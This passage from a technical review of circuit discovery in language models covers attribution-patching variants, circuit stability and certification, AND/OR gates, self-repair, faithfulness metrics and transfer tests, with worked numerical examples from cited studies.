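Two later methods try to improve the estimate with little extra computation. EAP-IG gives every step along the path equal weight, even if the activation moves much further in some steps than in others. CEAP, introduced by Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, weights each gradient by how far the activation moves in that step. Suppose the activation in the example follows 2x² as the input moves from x = 0 to x = 1. With many small steps, EAP-IG estimates the size of the effect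 as 1.41, while CEAP gives exactly 1. Wu and colleagues prove that when a function is a sum of separate branches, CEAP ranks the branches in the order of their true patching effects, and that EAP-IG may not.

Relevance patching, which Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) introduced in *RelP*, replaces the gradient altogether:

RelP(n) = (z′ₙ − zₙ) · ρₙ,

where n is a component and ρₙ is a coefficient that comes from passing the output score backwards through the network. The rules for this backward pass hold part of each nonlinear step constant, so that the total credit stays the same from layer to layer. Take the activation function SiLU(x) = x·σ(x), where σ(x) is a number between 0 and 1. At x = −1.28 its output is −0.28, but its gradient is zero, so a gradient method gives x no credit. Relevance patching treats σ(x) as a constant 0.22, and 0.22 × −1.28 gives back the −0.28.

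Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested this on 100 pairs of indirect object prompts in eight models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the scores correlated with real patching at 0.956, compared with 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching, the method behind EAP.

### Neurons, learned features and attribution graphs

Much of the circuit work from 2025 and 2026 uses units smaller than an MLP block. One way to get such units is to train a transcoder, which *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery* describes as approximating an MLP block with features, only a few of which are active at a time. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that the model's own neurons work just as well.

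Neurons had looked bad in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used the output of the MLP block, where a final matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues read the neurons before that mixing, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. With relevance patching as the scoring method, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B gave nearly perfect faithfulness on subject-verb agreement. Ablating those neurons also removed nearly all of the behaviour. However, the circuit includes only MLP neurons, so it leaves out what the attention heads contribute.

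Researchers often present such results as an attribution graph, which describes how the model processes a single prompt. The nodes are the features or neurons that matter on that prompt, and each edge is weighted by how much one node contributes to another. These contributions add up only if the steps between nodes are linear, which they are not in a transformer. Researchers therefore calculate the graph on a replacement model that is linear between the nodes and stays close to the original model on that prompt.

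Arora and colleagues build their replacement model by freezing the attention weights, the divisor in layer normalisation and part of each activation function at the values they have on the prompt. This doesn't change the output on that prompt, and they test the finished circuit on the original model. A replacement model can also use transcoders in place of the MLP blocks. Its units may then be easier to interpret, but the transcoders don't reproduce the blocks exactly, so the graph needs error terms that nobody can interpret.

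These graphs can show something about how a computation is organised. Arora and colleagues repeated a 2025 case study in which a model names the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small groups of neurons that represented the state, which was the intermediate step, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

Freezing attention weights hides steps that work by changing where a head attends. In the 2022 circuit for identifying indirect objects, the S-inhibition heads affect the name mover heads this way. With the attention weights frozen, that effect is zero by construction, so the graph omits it.

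### How much the circuit moves

Researchers have measured how much circuits change when the prompts or settings change. They usually use the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits with 100 edges each, 72 of them shared, score 72/128, or about 0.56.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) first measured exact patching effects in GPT-2 Small on each prompt separately. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. Because these effects are exact, the variation comes from the model, and a better estimate would not remove it. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

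They then ran EAP-IG on three tasks in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, changing the prompts in three ways. For the bootstrap, they made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original set, so some prompts repeated and others dropped out.

| Change to the prompts | Average overlap between circuits | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 44% |
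| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Oddly, the mildest change, reshuffling one dataset, gave the lowest overlap, 0.56. The rows are not fully comparable, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts, but 0.56 is low even without the comparison.

Changing the settings had a larger effect. For Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, the changes were to how EAP-IG combines scores across prompts and which replacement values it uses. One version gave 28 edges and the other 10, with three edges shared (an overlap of 0.086). Both circuits disagreed with the model on about 20% of prompts, so neither was clearly worse. The overlaps on indirect objects were equally low, but they are weaker evidence because those circuits, which had between 3 and 12 edges, disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts and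 so explained little of its behaviour.

Wu and colleagues separate three sources of variation, the first of which is resampling. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits in four models. The circuits CEAP found overlapped across samples about as much as EAP-IG's, or more, so part of the instability comes from the scoring method.

Rephrasing is harder to deal with. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 Small. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. This is consistent with the 0.799 in the table because Méloux and colleagues compared circuits that were each averaged over a whole dataset. An average over a mixture of templates can be stable even if no single template uses all of its edges.

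The last source is variation in faithfulness from prompt to prompt, which Wu and colleagues consider mostly harmless. They measure unfaithfulness as the distance of the faithfulness ratio from 1, and on one prompt it reached about 20. The ratio divides by the change in the full model's output between the corrupted and clean prompts, which is sometimes tiny. If the model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, unfaithfulness is 20, even though the two changes differ by only 0.2.

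*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) is the widest test of analytic choices. It tests whether two competent analysts would file the same explanation of a model under the EU AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. The study combined options for seven choices in analysing indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small: scoring method, ablation, corrupted prompts, evaluation metric, size threshold, prompt wording and random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers contribute most and how many components take part.

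The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement, at 41.1%, attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in early layers. The second most common, at 28.5%, attributed it to a few components, mainly in late layers. Holding the evaluation metric constant lowered the disagreement to 59.4%, and holding any other single choice constant lowered it by at most about three percentage points. The random seed made almost no difference.

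Much of this disagreement is about circuit size. A third of the circuits had 10 edges and over a quarter had 10,000, and a circuit of the first size can have an overlap of at most 0.001 with one of the second. The median overlap of 0.04 is therefore weaker evidence of disagreement than it looks. Mahale also compared only circuits of equal size and removed size from the statement, which reduced the disagreement to 27.1%. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the search does better than chance.

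But 27.1% understates the disagreement, because it includes circuits with 5,000 or more edges, for which the statement never changed. Among circuits of up to 2,000 edges, the ones people would try to interpret, pairs of equal size disagreed between 34% and 58% of the time. These results all come from one small model and one task.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to extract the circuit many times and report the spread. Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 bootstrap samples and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8. With ACDC, this means running an already slow search at least 100 times. EAP and related methods need much less computation because they score each prompt separately, so a researcher can save those scores and repeat only the averaging and selection.

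Bootstrapping doesn't test how the analyst's own choices affect the result. To test this, Mahale proposes listing all the defensible settings, running every combination and reporting what percentage support the most common claim. A regulator might require 80% or 95%, and the 41.1% in Mahale's study would meet neither threshold. The method takes many searches, 1,320 in that study, and people will disagree about which settings to include.

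Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee instead of a measured spread. Their procedure works with any search method:

1. Delete each prompt from the dataset with probability p, and find a circuit from the prompts that remain.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears.
3. Keep a component if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, allowing for sampling error, and reject it if it is absent from more than that share.
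4. Make no decision about the remaining components, and leave them out of the circuit.

With 99.9% confidence, each decision to keep or reject a component would stay the same after any r additions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋.

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, this gives log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, which rounds down to 1, so the guarantee covers a change to a single prompt. Anani and colleagues reach r = 59 in some experiments, but according to the formula, this requires deleting about 99% of the prompts in each run, which is practical only with a large dataset.

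Saving intermediate results keeps the running time to about 2.4 times that of one ordinary search. The circuits also get smaller. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, the share of edges needed for full accuracy fell from 30% to 12.9%, and on Greater-Than it fell from 4% to 1%. The guarantee covers only changes to the prompts. Switching the metric or the ablation may still produce a different circuit, and if the search method makes the same mistake on every subsample, the certified circuit will contain that mistake.

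### What a fast search cannot guarantee

Better scores and more repetition don't remove every limit. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard it is to find various kinds of circuits in multilayer perceptrons, with single neurons as the units. One problem they studied is finding a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the model's output on one input when all other neurons are set to zero.

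They prove that this problem is NP-complete, so no method can solve every case in a reasonable time unless P = NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Limiting the search to shallow networks doesn't help in general. They also prove that fast methods cannot guarantee finding even a circuit close to the smallest possible size.

Finding a circuit that works on every possible input is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit is a hard problem, whereas anyone can check a circuit for one input by running it.

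Adolfi and colleagues also define a less demanding goal that is easy to meet. They call a circuit quasi-minimal if it reproduces the output and contains at least one known neuron whose removal stops it from doing so. A fast method can find one because the full network works and the empty one doesn't, so if neurons are removed one by one, some removal must break the behaviour. The circuit just before that removal is quasi-minimal, though it may still contain many neurons that do nothing.

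Adolfi and colleagues think ACDC is well suited to finding circuits of this kind but unlikely to solve the harder problems. Suppose one head adds 5 to the output measure and another subtracts 5. Removing either head changes the measure by 5, so ACDC keeps both, although removing the two together would leave it unchanged. A circuit from ACDC or EAP may be small and faithful on the tested prompts, but neither method can rule out a smaller circuit, or a different one that works equally well.

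These are worst-case results, and a trained network could have a structure that makes the search easier. They also apply most directly to searches for neurons, and less directly to a graph of 144 heads. The analysis leaves open whether one can quickly find a circuit, with no limit on its size, from which nothing more can be removed. Some exact checks are feasible when the set of parts is small. For example, testing whether a behaviour survives the removal of every possible combination of ten chosen heads takes 1,023 ablations.

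## Testing whether the parts are necessary and sufficient

A search returns a circuit that did well on some set of prompts, but a different circuit might have done equally well. To find out what they can claim about the circuit they found, researchers intervene on all of it at once. They start from a clean or a corrupted prompt and change either the circuit or everything outside it. Miller and colleagues describe the four combinations in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*.

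| Prompt | What the experimenter does | Expected result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Corrupts the circuit | The behaviour disappears | The model needs something in the circuit |
| Corrupted | Restores the circuit | The behaviour returns | The circuit's clean activations are enough to bring it back |
| Clean | Corrupts everything else | The behaviour survives | The circuit is enough by itself |
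| Corrupted | Restores everything else | The behaviour stays absent | Nothing outside the circuit is enough |

An experimenter can test whether a circuit is sufficient by restoring its components in a corrupted run or by corrupting every edge outside it. In the first test, the clean signal can leave the circuit and reach the output along other edges. The second test is stricter because the signal can only travel through the circuit.

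Corrupting a whole circuit reveals little about its individual heads. If one head is essential, any set that includes it will pass the test for necessity, however many useless heads the set also contains.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

When a circuit's components are tested one at a time, the result depends on how they combine. Suppose components A and B both feed C, and C drives the output. Heimersheim and Nanda compare two versions of this circuit.

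In an AND gate, C is active only if A and B both are. Noising either A or B in a clean run switches C off, so noising finds both. Denoising A or B alone in a corrupted run doesn't activate C, because the other input is still corrupted, so denoising finds only C.

The results reverse in an OR gate, where either input is enough to activate C. Noising A changes nothing because B still activates C, but denoising A restores the output. A researcher who used only noising would conclude that neither A nor B matters.

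Some transformer heads depend on an earlier head and behave like part of an AND gate, while some have a backup and behave like one input of an OR gate.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add the ADDER gate, in which the contributions simply sum.

| Gate | Noising one input | Denoising one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Breaks the output | Changes nothing |
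| OR | Changes nothing | Restores the output |
| ADDER | Weakens the output | Partly restores the output |

Most search methods use only noising, so they miss some or all of the inputs to an OR gate. ACDC keeps only the last input it tests. EAP can miss all of them because it scores each edge with the others intact.

Chen and colleagues run the search once with noising and once with denoising, then compare the two circuits. They label an edge AND if it appears only in the noising circuit, OR if it appears only in the denoising circuit, and ADDER if it appears in both. This works only if the two circuits are about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will include ADDER edges that the denoising circuit leaves out, and the comparison will mislabel them as AND edges. Chen and colleagues therefore give both circuits the same number of edges as a working assumption.

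They tried the method with three search algorithms on GPT-2 Small. In the circuit for identifying indirect objects, the inputs to an OR gate almost always came from heads to which the 2022 study had assigned the same role, as one would expect of backups. The inputs to an AND gate usually came from heads with different roles.

Removing a combined circuit also damaged the model more than removing a noising circuit of the same size. Combined circuits were more repeatable too: when Chen and colleagues reran ACDC with different random seeds, pairs of 5,000-edge noising circuits differed by about 127 more edges than pairs of combined circuits did. Some of the variation between circuit searches therefore comes from arbitrary choices between interchangeable edges.

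One of their checks is weaker than it looks. They removed single edges labelled OR and found that the output barely changed, but an edge gets that label partly because noising it had little effect. They also acknowledge that the combined circuits are no more faithful than ordinary ones. This is expected, because a circuit needs only one input of each OR gate to be faithful.

### Two pathways that are each enough

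When two or more pathways are each enough to produce the same output, the output is overdetermined. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. The input X is 0 or 1, components A and B both copy X, and the output is Y = A OR B, so the network outputs X by two pathways.

Ablation here means setting a component to 0. If we ablate B, then Y = A = X, so the circuit {A} is perfectly faithful. The circuit {B} is perfectly faithful for the same reason, and so is {A, B}. We can't use minimality to choose between {A} and {B}, because they are equally small, and minimality rules out {A, B}, the only circuit that includes everything the network uses. Any other criterion that treats A and B alike also fails to separate {A} from {B}, since swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

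Interventions on single components do show which circuit is correct. The table compares the network's output with each circuit's prediction. A circuit that leaves out a component fixes it at 0, so it predicts that setting that component has no effect.

| Intervention | Network | Circuit {A} | Circuit {B} | Circuit {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
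| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |

Only circuit {A, B} gives the right output in every row. Setting A to 0 shows that circuit {A} is incomplete, in the same way as the completeness test of Wang and colleagues.

### An explanation as a set of answers

The example belongs to a more general proposal in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which treats an explanation as a surrogate for the network. A surrogate is a simpler model that answers causal questions about the network, such as what the output would be if A were 1. Researchers should declare which questions they want answered and how much weight each one has, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they measure errors. The score of an explanation e is then

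L(e) = average over the declared questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D is the measure of error, and lower is better. Suppose the questions are the five rows of the table with equal weight, X is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and D is the probability of a wrong answer. Circuit {A} is wrong half the time in two of the five rows, so L = (0.5 + 0.5)/5 = 0.2. Circuit {B} also scores 0.2, and {A, B} scores 0.

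Faithfulness is the special case that uses only the question in the first row, on which all three circuits score 0. When explanations tie for the best score like this, the task is non-identifiable. The proposal is that researchers should then report every tied explanation, not just the one their method happened to return. Exhaustive searches of small networks trained on toy tasks have found many such ties.

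A researcher can declare questions that favour the explanation they already like, although readers can see the choice. Dropping awkward questions can't break a tie between explanations that answer every question exactly. Those explanations will still answer the remaining questions exactly, and others may too.

A faithfulness score alone doesn't single out the algorithm a network runs. Someone who thinks the network really runs one particular algorithm may object that which one it runs doesn't depend on what anyone decides to ask. That may be so, but they still need further evidence to identify it.

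We knew which interventions would separate A from B. Large networks are harder to test because two pathways may be interchangeable on some prompts but not on others, and nobody knows beforehand which interventions will tell them apart.

### Self-repair

A further complication in real networks is that ablating one component can change what the others do. The backup name mover heads in GPT-2 Small were an early example.

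McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same thing in a model with 7 billion parameters. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they compared two measures of how much a layer matters. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let everything after it recompute. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though they had expected it to be at least as large because ablation should also disrupt later layers that rely on the missing one.

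When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, later layers compensated. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout was the source of backup heads.

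Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single heads, ordinary text and several families of models. They define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many later heads showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. The model sometimes did better without the ablated head. The 70% figure therefore can't be used to correct other ablation results.

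Perhaps 30% of the self-repair involves no backup component at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Ablating a head tends to shorten the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream counts for more. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

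Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so the 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the loss. How often the divisor shrinks also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, it shrank on 91% of the tokens tested under resampling ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

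Self-repair makes components look less important than they are. A large effect usually remains visible because the repair is incomplete, but a small effect after ablation is poor evidence that a head did nothing in the intact model.

### How far a faithfulness score can move

The faithfulness score of a whole circuit is just as sensitive to experimental details. The indirect-object circuit's score of 87% came from mean ablation of whole heads, with each head in the circuit kept only at the token positions where the circuit uses it. Miller and colleagues changed these choices and got scores from below 0% to above 100% for the same circuit. Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score, while ablating at every position lowered it. The version closest to the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, with edges at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%.

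A circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging across prompts comes before or after the percentage is calculated. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gives their circuit a substantially higher score. Scores for single prompts also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can have a good average score and still disagree with the model on many prompts.

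Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task. One of their examples is a tiny transformer that runs a known program to compute what fraction of the letters so far are "x". One edge in it carries only information about position, which is the same in clean and corrupted prompts of equal length. Resampling therefore leaves that information intact and the edge looks unnecessary, but zero ablation destroys it and makes the edge look essential.

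This explains why ACDC seemed to do badly on such programs when it used corrupted activations. Conmy and colleagues had compared its results with the edges that are necessary under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues compared the results with the edges that are necessary under resampling, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

### Tests with a pass mark

A score of 87% doesn't say whether the circuit is good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced scores with statistical tests that a circuit can pass or fail. Three of the tests are strict:

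- **Equivalence** asks whether the circuit and the full model beat each other about equally often across prompts.
- **Independence** asks whether removing the circuit destroys all the relevant information. If it does, how well the remainder does on a prompt should be unrelated to how well the full model does.
- **Minimality** asks whether each edge matters more than an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, Shi and colleagues add random paths to the circuit and measure what happens when they remove an edge from one of them.

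They applied the tests to two circuits in transformers that run known programs and to four that researchers had found in trained models. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in Python documentation.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
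| Two known programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that fail every test are the two from GPT-2 Small, while the induction and docstring circuits come from toy transformers. Removing about half the edges in the Greater-Than circuit, or 20% of those in the indirect-object circuit, has little effect on faithfulness.

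The equivalence test measures how often the circuit outscores the model, but not by how much. It would therefore fail a circuit that scored slightly below the model on every prompt, and pass one that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest. Passing the equivalence or independence test also means only that the data showed no clear violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss real violations.

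They also used easier tests that compare a circuit with random ones. The indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so they are far from arbitrary. Removing any of the four circuits from trained models did more damage than removing the same number of random edges from outside it.

The amount of damage caused by ablating a circuit is a poor guide to the circuit's quality. For the indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits, replacing the circuit's activations with corrupted ones hurt performance more than replacing all of the model's activations. This did not happen with zero ablation, which sets activations to zero.

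*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a different comparison with a network that has learned nothing. The title comes from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. The equivalent for AI is to randomise a network's weights, run the same interpretability method on it, and check whether the method still produces an explanation.

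If N randomised networks produce k explanations that fit at least as well as the one from the trained network, then

p = (1 + k)/(N + 1).

With 20 randomised networks and k = 0, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The researchers applied this test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer of BERT, an older language model, but none did significantly better than probes on randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the vectors for individual words, and random layers preserve it.

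They did not try the test on circuits. To do so, researchers would have to repeat the whole search on each randomised network. A randomised network can't do the original task, so they would score each circuit on how well it reproduces that network's own outputs. Researchers could also randomise only some layers or use a partly trained model, which would test narrower claims about where the computation happens.

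### Neurons that matter without carrying the answer

Comparing a group of parts with random parts does not show how much of the group is necessary. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, November 2026) demonstrates this, starting from an example published by the interpretability company Goodfire. Removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", and removing 18 random neurons did not. Yavuz used smaller models and groups of 12 neurons. Each group has only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could measure every one.

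The first of two experiments tested Qwen3-0.6B on ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Yavuz picked 12 neurons by how much zeroing them hurt performance, then measured the logit difference between the two options (the "margin"). Zeroing all 12 cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effects of zeroing each neuron individually summed almost exactly to the combined effect, and zeroing the same 12 cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

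By the usual standards, these neurons look like part of the mechanism for recalling capitals, but there is no sign that their activations contain anything about Paris or Stockholm. When Yavuz replaced the activations with the ones from other capital questions, the margin changed by about 1% at most. The activations were nearly the same on every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical variation of only 0.12. Zeroing them does harm because the model relies on this near-constant signal.

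The second experiment used questions with an intermediate step, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to his father's killer. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" and checked whether the model now preferred "Simba". Yavuz calls this change in preference a flip. The study included only questions the model could already answer with a reasonable margin.

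| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by the 12 chosen neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fewest neurons that flip an answer | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped questions where two subsets with no neuron in common each flip the answer | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The full group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, 4 neurons were enough in the Qwen model, 8 in Llama and 7 in Gemma. Yavuz identified the non-overlapping subsets from the logits and didn't check what text the model would generate with each.

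These neurons were much more closely tied to their question, with similar effects when Yavuz rephrased it and much weaker effects on other questions. But part of the effect was just disruption. Activations from an unrelated two-step question also cut the margin, by 85% to 92% in the median case, compared with 152% to 189% for activations from the matching simpler question. A cut of more than 100% is a flip. Yavuz therefore doesn't claim that the neurons represent only the intermediate answer.

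Simple addition could produce most of the pattern of non-overlapping subsets, even without OR gates. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin starts at 5.5, any six neurons can flip the answer, so the 12 can be split into two halves that each flip it. If the margin starts at 6.5, a flip takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven out of 12 must overlap. The neurons do the same thing in both cases, and only the starting margin differs.

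The results fit this reading fairly well. A model in which the neurons' effects add up, scaled down by about 20%, accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. Non-overlapping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the exact split deserves little weight.

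The study is small. It intervenes only at the last token of the prompt, uses one random group per question, and considers only subsets of 12 neurons that it had already selected. It recommends testing the chosen neurons with their own activations from other questions of the same kind, as well as testing random neurons, which takes little extra work.

### What a passed test leaves open

A circuit that passes these tests contains parts the model needs, or is enough to reproduce the behaviour, on the prompts and under the ablation the researchers used. The tests may still not show how the parts depend on one another, even in the network with two routes from X to Y.

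In a second version of that network, A still copies X and the output is still Y = A or B, but B copies X only when A is 0. Setting A, B or both to any value gives the same output as in the first version. Every test of the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} therefore has the same result in the two versions, including the single-component interventions that picked out {A, B}.

The two versions are nonetheless organised differently. In the original, both routes are active whenever X is 1. In the second, B is a backup that stays at 0 until A fails. An experimenter can tell them apart by reading B's value on an ordinary run with X = 1, or by ablating A and checking whether B changes. B changes only in the second version, because only there does it depend on A. McGrath and colleagues detected self-repair in a similar way, by recording what the later layers contributed before and after an ablation.

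## Checking whether one circuit holds for all inputs of a task

A circuit can pass tests of necessity and sufficiency on one set of prompts and still fail on other prompts that people would assign to the same task. Researchers check for this with a transfer test, in which they find a circuit on one kind of prompt, freeze its list of edges, and score it on another kind.

Suppose a model completes both statements and questions, and has two routes to the right answer, A and B. If both routes run on every prompt and either is enough, a search can keep just one. It might keep A when run on statements and B when run on questions. The two circuits would have no edge in common, yet each would work perfectly on the other's prompts. Now suppose the model uses A only for statements and B only for questions. The searches return the same two circuits, but each fails on the other's prompts. In this case,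 a search on a mixture of statements and questions returns A and B together, and that circuit is faithful on both.

Finding a different circuit for each of two kinds of prompt, or one circuit that is faithful on both, therefore doesn't establish whether the model processes them in the same way.

A low transfer score can also have causes unrelated to the circuit. The full model may do badly on the new prompts, so researchers have to score it on those prompts too. They also need to find a circuit of the same size on the new prompts for comparison, because some prompts are hard for any small circuit to cover. Wu and colleagues found that when a prompt changes the model's output only slightly, minor edges account for more of the change, so a circuit of fixed size captures less of it.

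### Many circuits, one mechanism

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran transfer tests on literal sequence copying, a task whose logic doesn't depend on which words appear in it. The model reads five unrelated words, a target word, ten more unrelated words, and then the first five again, and must output the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated five with random words, so nothing earlier in the prompt matches them.

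The words came from four bands, grouped by how often they occur in the Pythia models' training text. The researchers matched the bands for word length and added a control condition that sampled words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC on three fresh sets of prompts per condition in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

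The circuits initially appear specialised. In Pythia-1.4B, only about 27% of circuit edges appeared in all five conditions. In every model above 70 million parameters, circuits for rare words were larger than circuits for common ones. Circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In Pythia-1.4B, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between bands, so even two circuits from the same band shared only a little over half of their edges on average.

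To see what the differing edges do, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the universal core, meaning the edges found in all five conditions. They added the edges found in only one condition and measured which prompts benefited:

transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition.

An efficiency of 100% means that the edges help equally on every condition, and an efficiency near 0% means that they help only on the condition where the search found them. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own condition and by 0.733 on the others, an efficiency of 97%. Pythia-70M, which often fails the task, had the lowest efficiency, 81%. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by less than 0.03.

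A larger shared core, made of the edges found in at least three of the five conditions, recovers at least 99% of circuit performance in the models above 70 million parameters. The universal core recovers much less, only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. Redundant routes would explain this difference, because each search could drop a different route, leaving an edge that matters in most circuits missing from one.

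Bayat Makou and colleagues use the term phantom specialisation for this pattern, in which the circuits differ by type of input but there is no reliable sign that the computation does. They repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement, with another 75 circuits, and found transfer efficiency between 94% and 99%. Circuits for rare words were not consistently larger in this task, so the size difference seems specific to the copying task.

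### Whether the tests could have missed a difference

High transfer scores would mean little if the method gave them to every pair of circuits. To test for this, Bayat Makou and colleagues set up a positive control. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules and a cue that determines which one applies. Under one cue, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy the token that followed it. Under the other, it has to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

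Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads in three of the four layers damaged copying but not recall, and ablating the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse. The researchers therefore knew, before searching for circuits, that the two rules relied on different components.

Their method detected the difference in all six models. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect mechanisms as different as copying and recall. A pretrained model might have two mechanisms that are much more alike, and the control is weaker evidence that the method would distinguish those.

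Small differences are also hard to exclude. The transfer test has an 80% chance of detecting a circuit's advantage on its own band only if that advantage is at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Bayat Makou and colleagues found an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in all five models. They attribute it to resampling ablation, because it disappears under zero ablation. But zero ablation reduces the three largest models to near-chance accuracy, so an advantage would be hard to detect in them. Under mean ablation the advantage was not statistically significant, but in those three models it was about 5 to 7 points, larger than under resampling. Some of the advantage may therefore reflect real specialisation. The circuits also include or exclude each edge at all token positions at once, so the test would miss a difference between two bands that use the same edge at different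 positions.

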